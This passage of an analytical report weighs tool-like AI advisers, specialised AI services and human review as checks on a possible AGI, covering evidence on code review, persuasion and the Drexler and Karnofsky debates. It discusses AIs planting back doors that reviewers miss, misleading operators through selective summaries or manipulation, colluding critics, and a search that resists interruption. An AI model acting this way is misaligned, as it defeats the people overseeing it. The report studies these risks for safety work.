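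The last row matters most for an AGI. Based on that evidence, the engineers should expect to make a more capable AI's decisions slightly worse whenever they have the final say. They would still gain from its help. In the hotel-review task, people with access to the AI closed most of the gap between their performance and the AI's.

The average is only a rough guide because results varied enormously between experiments. About 85% of the comparisons came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, and in over 95% of cases the person heard the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (+0.19), though not clearly different from zero. Only three experiments divided a task in advance so that each partner did the part it was better at, and they also found a small positive effect that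 could easily be due to chance. All of the experiments predate the models people use now. With a stronger AI, people would make the results worse on more tasks, though a better division of the work could have the opposite effect.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

Later studies of programmers mostly measure whether AI helps people, without measuring how the AI would do alone. Their results conflict. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which AI made developers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks, and another study in which it made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. The paper's own study follows one company for more than two years.

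In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the shared version. Researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

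The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase was due to AI. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same month, and its main estimate is that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers weren't assigned to use AI at random. They don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the changes.

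Human review didn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, about 21% compared with about 39% before, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

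The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. If 11% went without human review before, and 32% of 3.1 times as many did afterwards, then the number without human review rose about ninefold. By the same arithmetic, the number that drew a human comment rose by about two-thirds, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before, though it covered a much smaller share of the code.

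Code quality did not drop suddenly, according to He and colleagues. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as roughly stable. They caution that these measures miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and that a high merge rate means little if reviewers have become less strict. I would add that a deliberately hidden flaw wouldn't show up in any of these measures until someone found it or used it.

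This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and a boss who had set a public target. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without visible AI involvement, and the typical rate for AI-assisted ones was 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears once the analysis adjusts for who contributed the changes. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the human review rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects active throughout. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, so the agents can't explain all of the shortfall.

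*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than human ones, even though four of the five agents it studied attracted more comments. But at He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The results may differ partly because the agents whose pull requests merged faster were doing smaller and simpler jobs, whereas He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author.

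### How often agents still need help

AI companies still steer their own agents, which suggests that human operators do more than get in the way. OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of its researchers' successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human effort. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work, and people set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

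This looks more like chess in 2000 than chess today, because the agents do most of the work and a person's occasional correction still seems to help. The figure doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without the intervention, since some corrections may only have reflected the person's preferences. It also covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI's automated classifier could determine. In the remaining successful tasks, up to half of the total, the agent did most of a day's work without anyone stepping in.

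Intervening to make a task succeed is also different from keeping it safe. A researcher who notices that an agent has misread the question will correct it, because the answer would otherwise be useless. If the agent answers the question perfectly but leaves a back door in the code, the researcher has no such reason to check the code.

### What a veto is worth

A person who makes the average decision slightly worse can still be worth keeping for the sake of a rare disaster. Take the hotel-review figures, where human involvement lowered accuracy from 73% to 69%, a cost of 0.04 extra errors per decision. Let p be the chance that a given decision by the AI would be disastrous, c the chance that the person stops it, and L the harm it would do, counted in ordinary errors. The person is worth keeping if

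p × c × L > 0.04

If one decision in 100,000 would be disastrous and the person would catch a tenth of those, the veto is worth keeping when a disaster is worse than 40,000 ordinary errors. A misjudged hotel review is nowhere near that bad, but the launch of a misaligned AGI easily could be. If the person would catch only one disaster in a thousand, the threshold rises to four million ordinary errors.

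The case for a human operator therefore depends heavily on c, which none of these studies measures. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, researchers scored people and AI on the same goal, so they didn't test the value of overruling an AI with a different goal. The study by He and colleagues counted reviews, but a silent approval may catch almost nothing. A company could estimate c by planting harmful changes among the ordinary ones and counting how many its reviewers stop. That estimate would probably be too optimistic for an AGI, which could study the reviewers and pick the changes they were most likely to miss.

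## Is an AI that only answers and advises safe to use?

An operator can veto a dangerous plan only if they recognise the danger, and most of what they know about a tool's plan comes from the tool. Karnofsky thought people could rely on that information, because a tool has nothing to gain by misleading them. His critics replied that a very capable tool could mislead people even if it had nothing to gain.

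### Karnofsky's case for trusting a tool

Karnofsky expected a tool-AGI to make mistakes but not to deceive anyone deliberately. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the part of the 2012 critique on tools, he accepted that it might misread a question and rank a bad option first. He thought people could find such mistakes by examining the tool's reasoning.

He also wanted to use a tool-AGI to work out how to build a safe agent. People could ask it to predict what an agent with a particular utility function would do, and experiment before they switched an agent on. He thought this might make the existing theory of safe agents obsolete.

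Some people had told Karnofsky that an AI would become an AGI by rewriting its own code, and that this would turn it into an agent. He doubted both claims. He suggested that a tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, leaving its operators with a better tool. Others worried that a tool might do something dangerous to collect the data it needed. Karnofsky answered that it would work with the data it had and report what else would be useful to collect, and why.

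All of this depends on developers being able to separate calculating from executing in an AGI, as they can in ordinary software. Karnofsky suspected, without much confidence, that this would always be possible, because any intelligent system lists and scores its options before it acts.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity Karnofsky was criticising, objected that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that nobody had turned into a program. In Karnofsky's own sketch, the tool considers every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it by what the user asked for, and reports the action with the highest score. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) lists four things the sketch leaves unexplained: how the tool would understand what the user wants, predict what each action would do, choose among far more plans than it could check, and explain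 its choice.

He uses the Rubik's Cube to show how hard the choosing is. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They had to study the structure of the puzzle and invent new software. A tool that planned better than people would have to do similar work, writing and running its own programs, which would make it much harder to understand than a route finder.

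Explaining the choice may be harder still. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people can't verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted.

If the operators insisted on plans they understand, the tool would have to predict how people will react to its words and choose the words accordingly. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a reader in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The tool predicted this reaction accurately, and its scoring method would rate the answer as excellent.

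A tool can also mislead people by leaving something out. Every action has too many effects to list, so the tool has to select the ones that matter to the reader. Yudkowsky imagines a plan that frees up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. If the tool has no information that people value their music, its report may not mention the loss.

Karnofsky responded with a procedure based on AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Programmers would have a workable approximation of AIXI calculate its best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions about the policy's effects. They would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means.

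Yudkowsky thought most of the difficulty was hidden in the printing step. AIXI predicts its inputs using an enormous mixture of programs, none of which has to represent the world in terms of people or houses, so there is no simple way to translate them into English. Its goals can also refer only to its inputs, so the operators couldn't direct it at something they want in the outside world.

Karnofsky pointed out that he couldn't read Google Maps's calculations either, but could still get what he needed from the route map. Yudkowsky doubted that the same would be true of more complex systems. The winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be very hard to say why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had ways to find out, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

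Google Maps is trustworthy partly because drivers find out when it is wrong. A bad route delays them by ten minutes, and the developers can learn from millions of journeys. Engineers who ask a tool whether to launch a new AI may get only one answer, with no chance to learn from a mistake. Yudkowsky mainly argues that developers who choose a tool would still need people who specialise in making AI safe. He doesn't claim that any particular failure is certain, and he leaves open that something like a tool could turn out to be the best design.

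### What Karnofsky conceded

By 2016 Karnofsky had become an advocate of work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that he had once assumed experts had good reasons for ignoring the subject, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for one of those reasons. In a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls watching the reaction to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on AI risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He saw no AI researchers use an argument like his against the book.

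He also conceded two technical points that he had thought unlikely in 2012. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system arrives at its answers.

The loss of transparency hurts Karnofsky's case more, because people were supposed to catch a tool's mistakes by examining its reasoning. The other point has held up better, since companies sold chatbots that could answer questions on almost anything before they sold agents that could do long jobs on their own. In 2016 Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but with a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. Neither concession gives a tool a motive to deceive people.

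### Plans that people cannot follow

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, looked at what could go wrong even if a superintelligent tool had no goals beyond the task people gave it. Suppose they ask it how to prevent human suffering. Its top-scoring plan is to kill everyone, and a lower-scoring plan is something people would welcome. An agent would carry out the top plan, but a tool's operators would read the list, reject that plan, and choose the other.

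So far the tool is clearly safer. But a realistic list would be much longer and might not contain any acceptable plans. Armstrong thinks even a bad list would be useful, because the operators would see that the tool had misunderstood them and could correct it and ask again.

That only works if the operators can tell what a plan would do. Even a superintelligence's plan to kill everyone would probably be a long series of instructions to fund one laboratory, run a certain program and email a particular politician, and no single step would look alarming. The operators would have to rely on the tool's summary, which must leave out nearly everything to be short enough to read. To decide what to leave out, the tool needs a standard for what people care about. If that standard is wrong, the summary of a terrible plan could look fine. The designers would therefore still have to do much of the work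 of getting human values right, which building a tool was supposed to spare them.

The same thing could happen on a smaller scale to the engineers judging a new AI. An assistant might suggest 40,000 small changes to the design and summarise them in a page. The engineers can judge whether the page makes sense, but not whether it matches the changes. They could ask a different assistant to check, which would help as long as the two don't make the same mistakes.

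### Would a tool recommend becoming an agent?

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong (2014) gives what he calls a somewhat weaker argument. Someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal, using only the money, energy and influence they have. The best plan uses their resources as effectively as possible, but they also have the AI, which may be more useful than everything else they own. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

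The operators could refuse such a blunt plan. Armstrong points out that a more complicated plan might create an agent as a side effect, or copy the AI's software into the design of one. It might also lead people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends. They would still approve every step, but the AI would in effect be acting through them.

One reader objected that a tool told to do a task and stop has no reason to create anything that carries on afterwards. Armstrong replied that a tool could suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, but the plan could still turn it into an agent. Another reader thought future tools would probably develop from earlier ones that had never done this, and asked at what point the behaviour would start. Armstrong was confident he could construct a simple example, but said that finding out how far it applies to real systems would be a much longer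 project.

Armstrong's title overstates his argument. A tool can rank a plan first without preferring that people adopt it. Armstrong says the tool might hide its plan, but only if it is programmed to have such a preference. Otherwise, his argument is mainly a warning that operators may well agree to hand more of the work to the AI, since that is often the most effective plan, as companies have found with their coding assistants.

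### Dangerous plans without any intent

Bostrom argues in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* that a powerful search for solutions can return something dangerous even if nothing in the software resembles a wish to do harm. The search finds whatever meets the user's criteria for a solution, including things the user would have ruled out if they had thought of them.

In one experiment he describes, a program searched for a circuit that would produce a regular, oscillating signal. The researchers had left out a component that seemed essential, so when the program found a circuit that worked, they first concluded that it shouldn't. The circuit turned out to be a crude radio that was picking up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. This was harmless, and the researchers could take the circuit apart to see what it did. If a program produced a plan for a country's economy, people might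 not discover that it worked in an unexpected way until they had put it into effect.

Bostrom also worries that the search itself could be dangerous. A sophisticated program might plan how to search, and its plan could include getting more computing power or stopping people from interrupting it. This could happen before the program recommended anything, so a veto over recommendations wouldn't prevent it. Karnofsky's tool avoids this danger if it cannot act outside its own calculations. Ensuring that requires secure computers as well as a design intended to prevent outside action, particularly when the tool writes and runs its own code.

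### Advice that isn't designed to win acceptance

In section 25 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler answers the worry that an AI adviser would manipulate the people it advises. He argues that an adviser has a reason to manipulate people if it chooses advice for the results of giving it, because it then does better when they accept the advice. An adviser could instead choose advice for the results it would have if people followed it. Such an adviser assumes that people accept its advice, so it gains nothing by getting them to do so.

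Suppose V is the value of the outcome if people follow a plan, V₀ is the value if they refuse, and q is the chance that they follow it. The two scores are:

score for giving the advice = qV + (1 − q)V₀

score if followed = V

Suppose the engineers ask what to do about a suspicious result in the new AI's tests, and refusing the advice leads to an outcome worth 20.

| Plan | Value if followed | Chance of acceptance | Score for giving the advice | Score if followed |
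|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch six months for more tests | 90 | 30% | 41 | 90 |
| Launch next month with extra monitoring | 60 | 90% | 56 | 60 |

The first score favours the launch, because the engineers would probably reject a delay. If the adviser could add a frightening, false claim that raised the chance of their accepting the delay from 30% to 95%, the score for giving that advice would rise from 41 to 86.5, making the dishonest recommendation to delay the highest-scoring option. The score if the advice is followed is 90 with or without the false claim.

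This also deals with the patient who asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool's answer scored well because of how the patient reacted to hearing it. A tool that scored treatments by what would happen if the patient took them would not count that reaction. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* had raised the same issue by asking whether a tool would predict what happens if people carry out an action or if the program outputs it.

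Drexler's reply removes one motive for manipulation, but V still has to be right. If V leaves out something people care about, the adviser will recommend a bad plan, even though it won't pressure anyone to accept it. The second score also doesn't prevent the adviser from recommending a plan that manipulates someone else. For example, a plan to send a letter to a regulator might score very well if followed, because the letter is misleading. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals, is a more thorough attempt to remove motives for manipulation.

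Drexler concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to people, whether or not the advice is good. A company can count how many customers accept a suggestion the same day, but it may need years to learn whether the suggestion was wise. AI companies already train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters often judge how convincing an answer seems.

### How persuasive AI already is

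If an adviser did aim to get its advice accepted, it would probably be good at it, judging by current models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the main design, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

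The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to use, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
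|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none was higher than the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

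The coaching is a small test of whether a tool can help people catch up with an AI. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, studied their old conversations, and saw what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. They could use the tool only to prepare, not during the conversations. A debater who could copy the AI's replies might have done as well as the AI, but the AI would have been doing the persuading.

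Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked much better. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 51 words and made it wait 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Operators could limit an adviser's output in the same way, although 51 words isn't much room to explain a complicated plan. Even with these limits, the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, who had been paid to prepare for 16 hours.

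The experiments don't show that AI advice is manipulative, because the AI was instructed to persuade and an advisory tool need not be. The experts competed against the AI, and the people it persuaded were members of the public discussing policy. Engineers judging a design in their own field might be harder to persuade. The only hint about how much expertise would help is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue beforehand, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. The experiments measured agreement, which can't be used to distinguish people who were misled from people who learned something true. An adviser that persuades people of good plans would be welcome, but its operators need a way to recognise bad plans without relying on how convincing they sound.

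### Building tools and not building AGI

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark helped found the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. More recently, both have argued that governments should encourage AI tools and prevent AGI, whereas Karnofsky had imagined an AGI that ran as a tool.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems with high levels of all three, and he would permit systems that are strong in one or two, with stricter rules for the more powerful ones. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely capable but narrow, and it has no autonomy. A self-driving car is autonomous and drives well, but does nothing else. It is an agent under this report's definitions, so Aguirre's permitted "tools" include some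 agents.

A chatbot can be general and highly capable and still stay within the rule, as long as it has little autonomy. But a programmer can often add autonomy by running the model's answers as commands. Aguirre would therefore also limit computing power, whatever software surrounds the model, to 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ per second for running it. These limits would weaken over time unless someone lowered them, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

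The obvious objection is that other developers may not comply. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) responds to people who want democracies to reach AGI before China does. He argues that nobody can win a race to build something nobody can control, and that tools could deliver most of what people hope to get from AGI, including new medicines. In his plan, the United States and China would each impose binding safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to do the same. Aguirre adds that very few manufacturers make advanced AI chips, so governments could track the chips.

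This is a reasonable answer to a government that agrees AGI would be uncontrollable. But a government that expects to control its own AGI, or suspects that a rival is cheating, still has a reason to build it. Outsiders can detect a large data centre much more easily than they can tell what it is running. If a single developer broke the rule and succeeded in building AGI, the rest of the world would have only its tools, which the AGI might be able to use too.

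## Could specialised AI services hold an AGI in check?

If one developer builds an AGI, people who have only AI tools could still be safe, provided the tools are good enough and already in use. Drexler makes the fullest case for this in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which sets out his model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He thinks somebody will probably build an AGI unless others actively prevent it. By then, he argues, ordinary AI products could be so capable that an AGI would have no special advantage over the people using them.

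### How services could add up to general intelligence

Drexler starts from the work AI developers do, whereas the older picture of AI risk centres on one machine that keeps getting better at improving itself and outpaces everyone else. Developers invent training algorithms, write benchmarks, search for better network designs, design chips and talk to customers. These jobs are only loosely connected, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. By 2017 researchers had automated parts of some of them, for example with programs that searched for better neural networks.

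If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate every task in AI research, since those are human tasks too. Each task that developers automate speeds up the others. For some time people would still have to tell the programs what to search for, but even partial automation would let them test their ideas much faster. Eventually the whole field could improve itself without any single program rewriting its own code. For example, a program that finds a better training method could pass it to the people or programs that train vision systems.

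In Drexler's view, general intelligence would come from the same process. He considers a system generally intelligent if it can keep developing new abilities, and a collection of services can do that if one of them develops new services. If a hospital wanted software to schedule its operating theatres, one service would work out what the hospital needs and ask about anything unclear. Others would propose designs, build them and test them, and another would monitor the finished scheduler for faults. The scheduler itself has no knowledge of how to build AI, and it can be a fixed piece of software that its developers test thoroughly before release. Some products would be agents, but with limited jobs.

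Self-driving cars show why he expects learning to stay separate from the product. A car that learned only from its own trips would be a worse product, because it might need years to meet a rare hazard. A manufacturer that pools data from N cars gathers the same amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and once one car makes an unusual error, the manufacturer can correct it in all of them. His prediction has held up fairly well, since large language models do most of their learning in a company's data centre and don't rewrite themselves while people use them.

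The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, compares specialised AI services to physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately.

### Why a translator could know everything and still only translate

Drexler's main example is machine translation. A good translator needs to know about chemistry, history, sport and jokes. He argues that a system could have superhuman knowledge of all these subjects and still only translate. Each text is a separate job that ends when the translation is finished, so long-term planning wouldn't improve the result.

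Translation systems were already moving in this direction. Google trained one model to translate between 12 pairs of languages, using 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), no more than its model for a single pair. The combined model performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Google's multilingual systems represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever the language. The systems were learning something about what the sentences meant, though they still only translated.

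For a task with clear limits, Drexler expects an AI to become less dangerous as its developers optimise it harder, though many people expect the opposite. He writes that well-optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", because developers want the job done quickly and cheaply and so remove any computation that doesn't contribute to it.

He calls it an open question how far this extends beyond translation. Telling engineers whether a new AI is safe to build is a job that ends once they have an answer, but running a company doesn't end in the same way. He warns that the knowledge that makes a good translator would create enormous risks if somebody used it to pursue profit without constraints.

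### His answer to the equal-use thesis

Drexler doesn't deny that an AGI could use people's tools. He denies that it would start ahead of them.

His argument depends on the order of events. An AI that improves itself until it can take over the world must first be good at building AI, so developers would have a very good AI-builder before anyone had a superhuman schemer. He expects them to use it to speed up their existing research and to make products. Sealing it inside an autonomous machine would be extra work, and they would lose the chance to test, compare and replace its parts. They would also gain little, because services could learn to do anything a customer could want from an AGI. The "comprehensive" in CAIS means effectively the same as the "general" in AGI.

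An AGI would therefore arrive in a world that already had AI able to plan, invent, hack and defend as well as it can. Drexler complains that the usual stories about AGI instead put a superintelligent machine among people with no comparable AI to help them.

He also thinks these stories confuse two kinds of advantage. Bostrom listed "superpowers" that a superintelligence might have, including hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so no two agents can have the same one at once. Drexler uses "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards. An AGI that could break into any bank's present computers within a minute would have a supercapability, but it would have no superpower if the banks had already used an equally good service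 to find and repair the flaws.

Let s be how well people do a job with the best available services, and a be how well the AGI does it alone. With access to the services, the AGI does at least as well as the larger of a and s. The equal-use thesis guarantees only that the AGI does no worse than s, but to have a superpower it must do far better. If the AGI gets about as much from the services as people do, it can do far better than s only when a is far above s. Drexler expects developers to have put the methods behind a into services before that happens.

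An AGI might get more from the services, though, by being better at choosing and combining them. This is a case of the earlier argument that an AGI could exploit any skill missing from a set of tools. Drexler replies that combining services is also a service, so a complete set would coordinate itself and give its users a single interface. From the outside, this could look much like a well-behaved AGI.

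An AGI with its own goals would still not have to wait for people to decide what they want, so it could act faster than its opponents even if it were no more capable. This is why Drexler relies so heavily on preparation.

### What people would have to prepare

Drexler imagines that, before any hostile AGI existed, some AI services would design attacks in simulated conflicts and others would design defences. The simulations would give the attackers better kinds of technology than real attackers were likely to have, and the defenders much more of everything. People would then build the defences that held, with resources to spare. They would also watch for anyone acquiring dangerous physical capabilities and step in when necessary.

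Defenders would need a reliable upper limit on what an AGI could physically do, but they wouldn't need to know what it wanted. If a group had at most two laboratories and a few hundred robots, the defences would only have to cope with the worst that those could produce. Poor defences might require strict limits on what everyone could own, while better defences could allow less intrusive limits.

The usual alternative was to build one AGI with the right values and let it run the world. Drexler thinks people would never agree on the values or trust the machine, and that other powers would attack before it could take control. His scheme needs agreement only on physical security, though that is still a lot to ask. A defence strong enough to stop any AGI could also stop any political opposition, so who controlled it would matter greatly. He acknowledges that his sketch raises more questions than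 he can explore, including how powerful governments would come to support it.

He cites operating systems with mathematical proofs of security to support the claim that defence can work. They are good evidence that a more intelligent attacker doesn't always get in. But a proof covers only the properties and assumptions stated in it, and an attacker may be able to persuade an employee to hand over the password instead. Given how persuasive current models already are, the employee may be the easier target.

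### Keeping the services from colluding

The defences would depend on AI systems roughly as capable as the AGI, and those systems might be misaligned too. In section 20, Drexler doesn't assume that any one of them is honest. He wants to arrange them so that they could deceive people only by keeping up a conspiracy, which would be very hard. His conditions apply to systems that answer questions.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | How to arrange it |
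|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Have several systems propose answers |
| The deception works even if some refuse to join | One refusal exposes it | Use several critics, any of which can object |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals | Set critics to find faults in the proposers' work |
| Repeated decisions that all can see | One-off decisions, mostly hidden | Use fixed copies that keep no memory between problems |
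| All of them know how the others are placed | They know little about each other | Give each system only what its task requires |

He points out that most of these choices are sensible anyway. Competing proposals and independent critics improve an answer even when nobody is lying.

The most important condition is that the critics differ from one another, which matters much more than how many there are. As a rough calculation, suppose the engineers ask ten critics to examine the new AI's design, and each has a 50% chance of keeping quiet about a hidden danger. If the critics are independent, all ten keep quiet about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). If they are copies of one model and always behave alike, all ten keep quiet half the time, so the last nine add no protection.

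Adding critics also produces more false objections. If ten independent critics each wrongly object to 5% of safe designs, about 40% of safe designs will draw at least one objection. The engineers then have to work out which objections are valid, and a misaligned critic could hide a valid objection among false ones.

Drexler considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems collude without communicating. Each works out that others like it must exist and that they will all reach the same plan by reasoning. He replies that systems this clever would also work out that very different systems exist, including some whose job is to expose collusion, so joining the plan would be risky. He agrees with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that the case for robust collusion rests on assumptions nobody has spelled out. That criticism is fair, but it isn't evidence that collusion would be rare.

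AI companies now run many of their systems in ways that better fit the left-hand column of the table. Anthropic's many research agents, for example, are presumably copies of a few models. Coding agents often work for hours in shared code, where each can see what others have done. Drexler noted in 2023 that memory and communication between models are optional, and that developers can make models differ through training and prompts. Both points are true, but a company loses some useful work whenever it turns off memory or communication, and models that share most of their training may share most of their faults.

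### The dangers that services create

Drexler acknowledges that comprehensive AI services would include the service of building a dangerous AGI, and he sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. Services would make an AGI easier to build for anyone who wanted one, whether out of ambition, malice or curiosity. They wouldn't solve the problem of controlling it, but Drexler claims they would reduce that problem, partly by helping people to understand it.

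Criminals and hostile governments could do harm with AI services without building an AGI. Legal products could do harm too, such as games designed to be addictive or messages designed to appeal to people whether or not the messages are true. Drexler thinks this kind of harm is hard to deal with because the people affected often welcome the products. In his view, the services model makes it easier to address what AI systems might choose to do, but leaves the harder question of how people will choose to use them.

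Alexander connects this with Christiano's worry that it is easier to point an AI at something countable, such as clicks or profits, than at making a website's users better off. Services might therefore help those with measurable aims more than others. This could put defenders at a disadvantage, because a burglar knows at once whether the door opened, while a guard may never learn which precautions mattered.

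### Would a single agent work better?

Drexler's order of events is plausible only if developers have no strong reason to prefer an integrated agent, and many of his critics think they do. Alexander gives the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack. A planner would have very few past cases to learn from, so it would need something like common sense, which people seem to get from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. Drexler answers that a system can have broad knowledge and reason across subjects without being an agent, but Alexander isn't sure this is right.

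He also wonders whether agents might be easier to train. Developers could put an AI in a simulated world and let it improve by trial and error, much as AlphaGo improved by playing itself. The AI might develop its own drives, and the developers might not notice or mind. He imagines a service that studies past attempts to obtain paperclips and suggests plans that get people 10% more of them. An agent that could invent entirely new methods would do far better, so he expects pressure to build it eventually. He knows Drexler disagrees but says he doesn't understand why.

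Much of the answer is in section 17, where Drexler asks what training one system to do everything would involve. Driving and witty conversation have different inputs, outputs and standards of success. Researchers at the time found it hard to transfer skills even between similar computer games. He thought developers would do better to train abilities thoroughly and separately, then combine them. For example, a driving system trained only on roads would rarely see a child run after a ball, but a separate model of human behaviour could learn about that from playgrounds.

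Later developments have weakened this part of the argument more than any other. Companies trained single models on enormous amounts of text, and the same model can now translate, write code, answer medical questions and hold a conversation. In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He wrote that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his claim that an integrated AGI would be harder to build, and that general agents might be reachable more directly than he had thought. He now thought people would likely develop them.

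He still thought they did not need to. A developer can give a general model a narrow job through extra training or written instructions, so generality makes specialisation easier. He knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent is more valuable, or safer, than a team of task-focused ones with the same abilities.

A narrow job is a weaker safeguard than a narrow ability. Google's 2016 translator couldn't hack a bank, however badly its training had gone. A general model that a company uses for translation may know how to, and only its training, its instructions and its lack of access stop it. Drexler himself recognised the problem in 2023, writing that language models can imitate many kinds of people and could readily act out the worst behaviour that people fear from agents, whether or not it served any rational purpose. Even if a translator has no reason to seek power, a model playing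 the part of a translator might still play another part.

Drexler once proposed a way to get general ability without dangerous knowledge. Developers would make several untrusted AIs compete to write the shortest program that could learn a wide range of tasks. A very short program is too small to contain knowledge of geography or psychology, or a plan to escape, so people could start from it and teach each copy only what its job required. The industry has mostly done the opposite, starting with a model trained on text about nearly everything and then trying to restrict what it does.

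### Could the services become an agent?

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) accepts that AI services will surpass people in many ways before any single AI does. But he argues that Drexler underestimates how far those services will merge into something like a single agent with goals. If he is right, CAIS could describe the early years accurately but be a poor guide to the years when AI becomes truly dangerous.

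In reply to this kind of worry, Drexler argues that a system made of agents needn't have a goal of its own. The shopkeepers in a town each want to make money, but the town as a whole has no goal. He still takes the worry seriously and asks for more research on when linked services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

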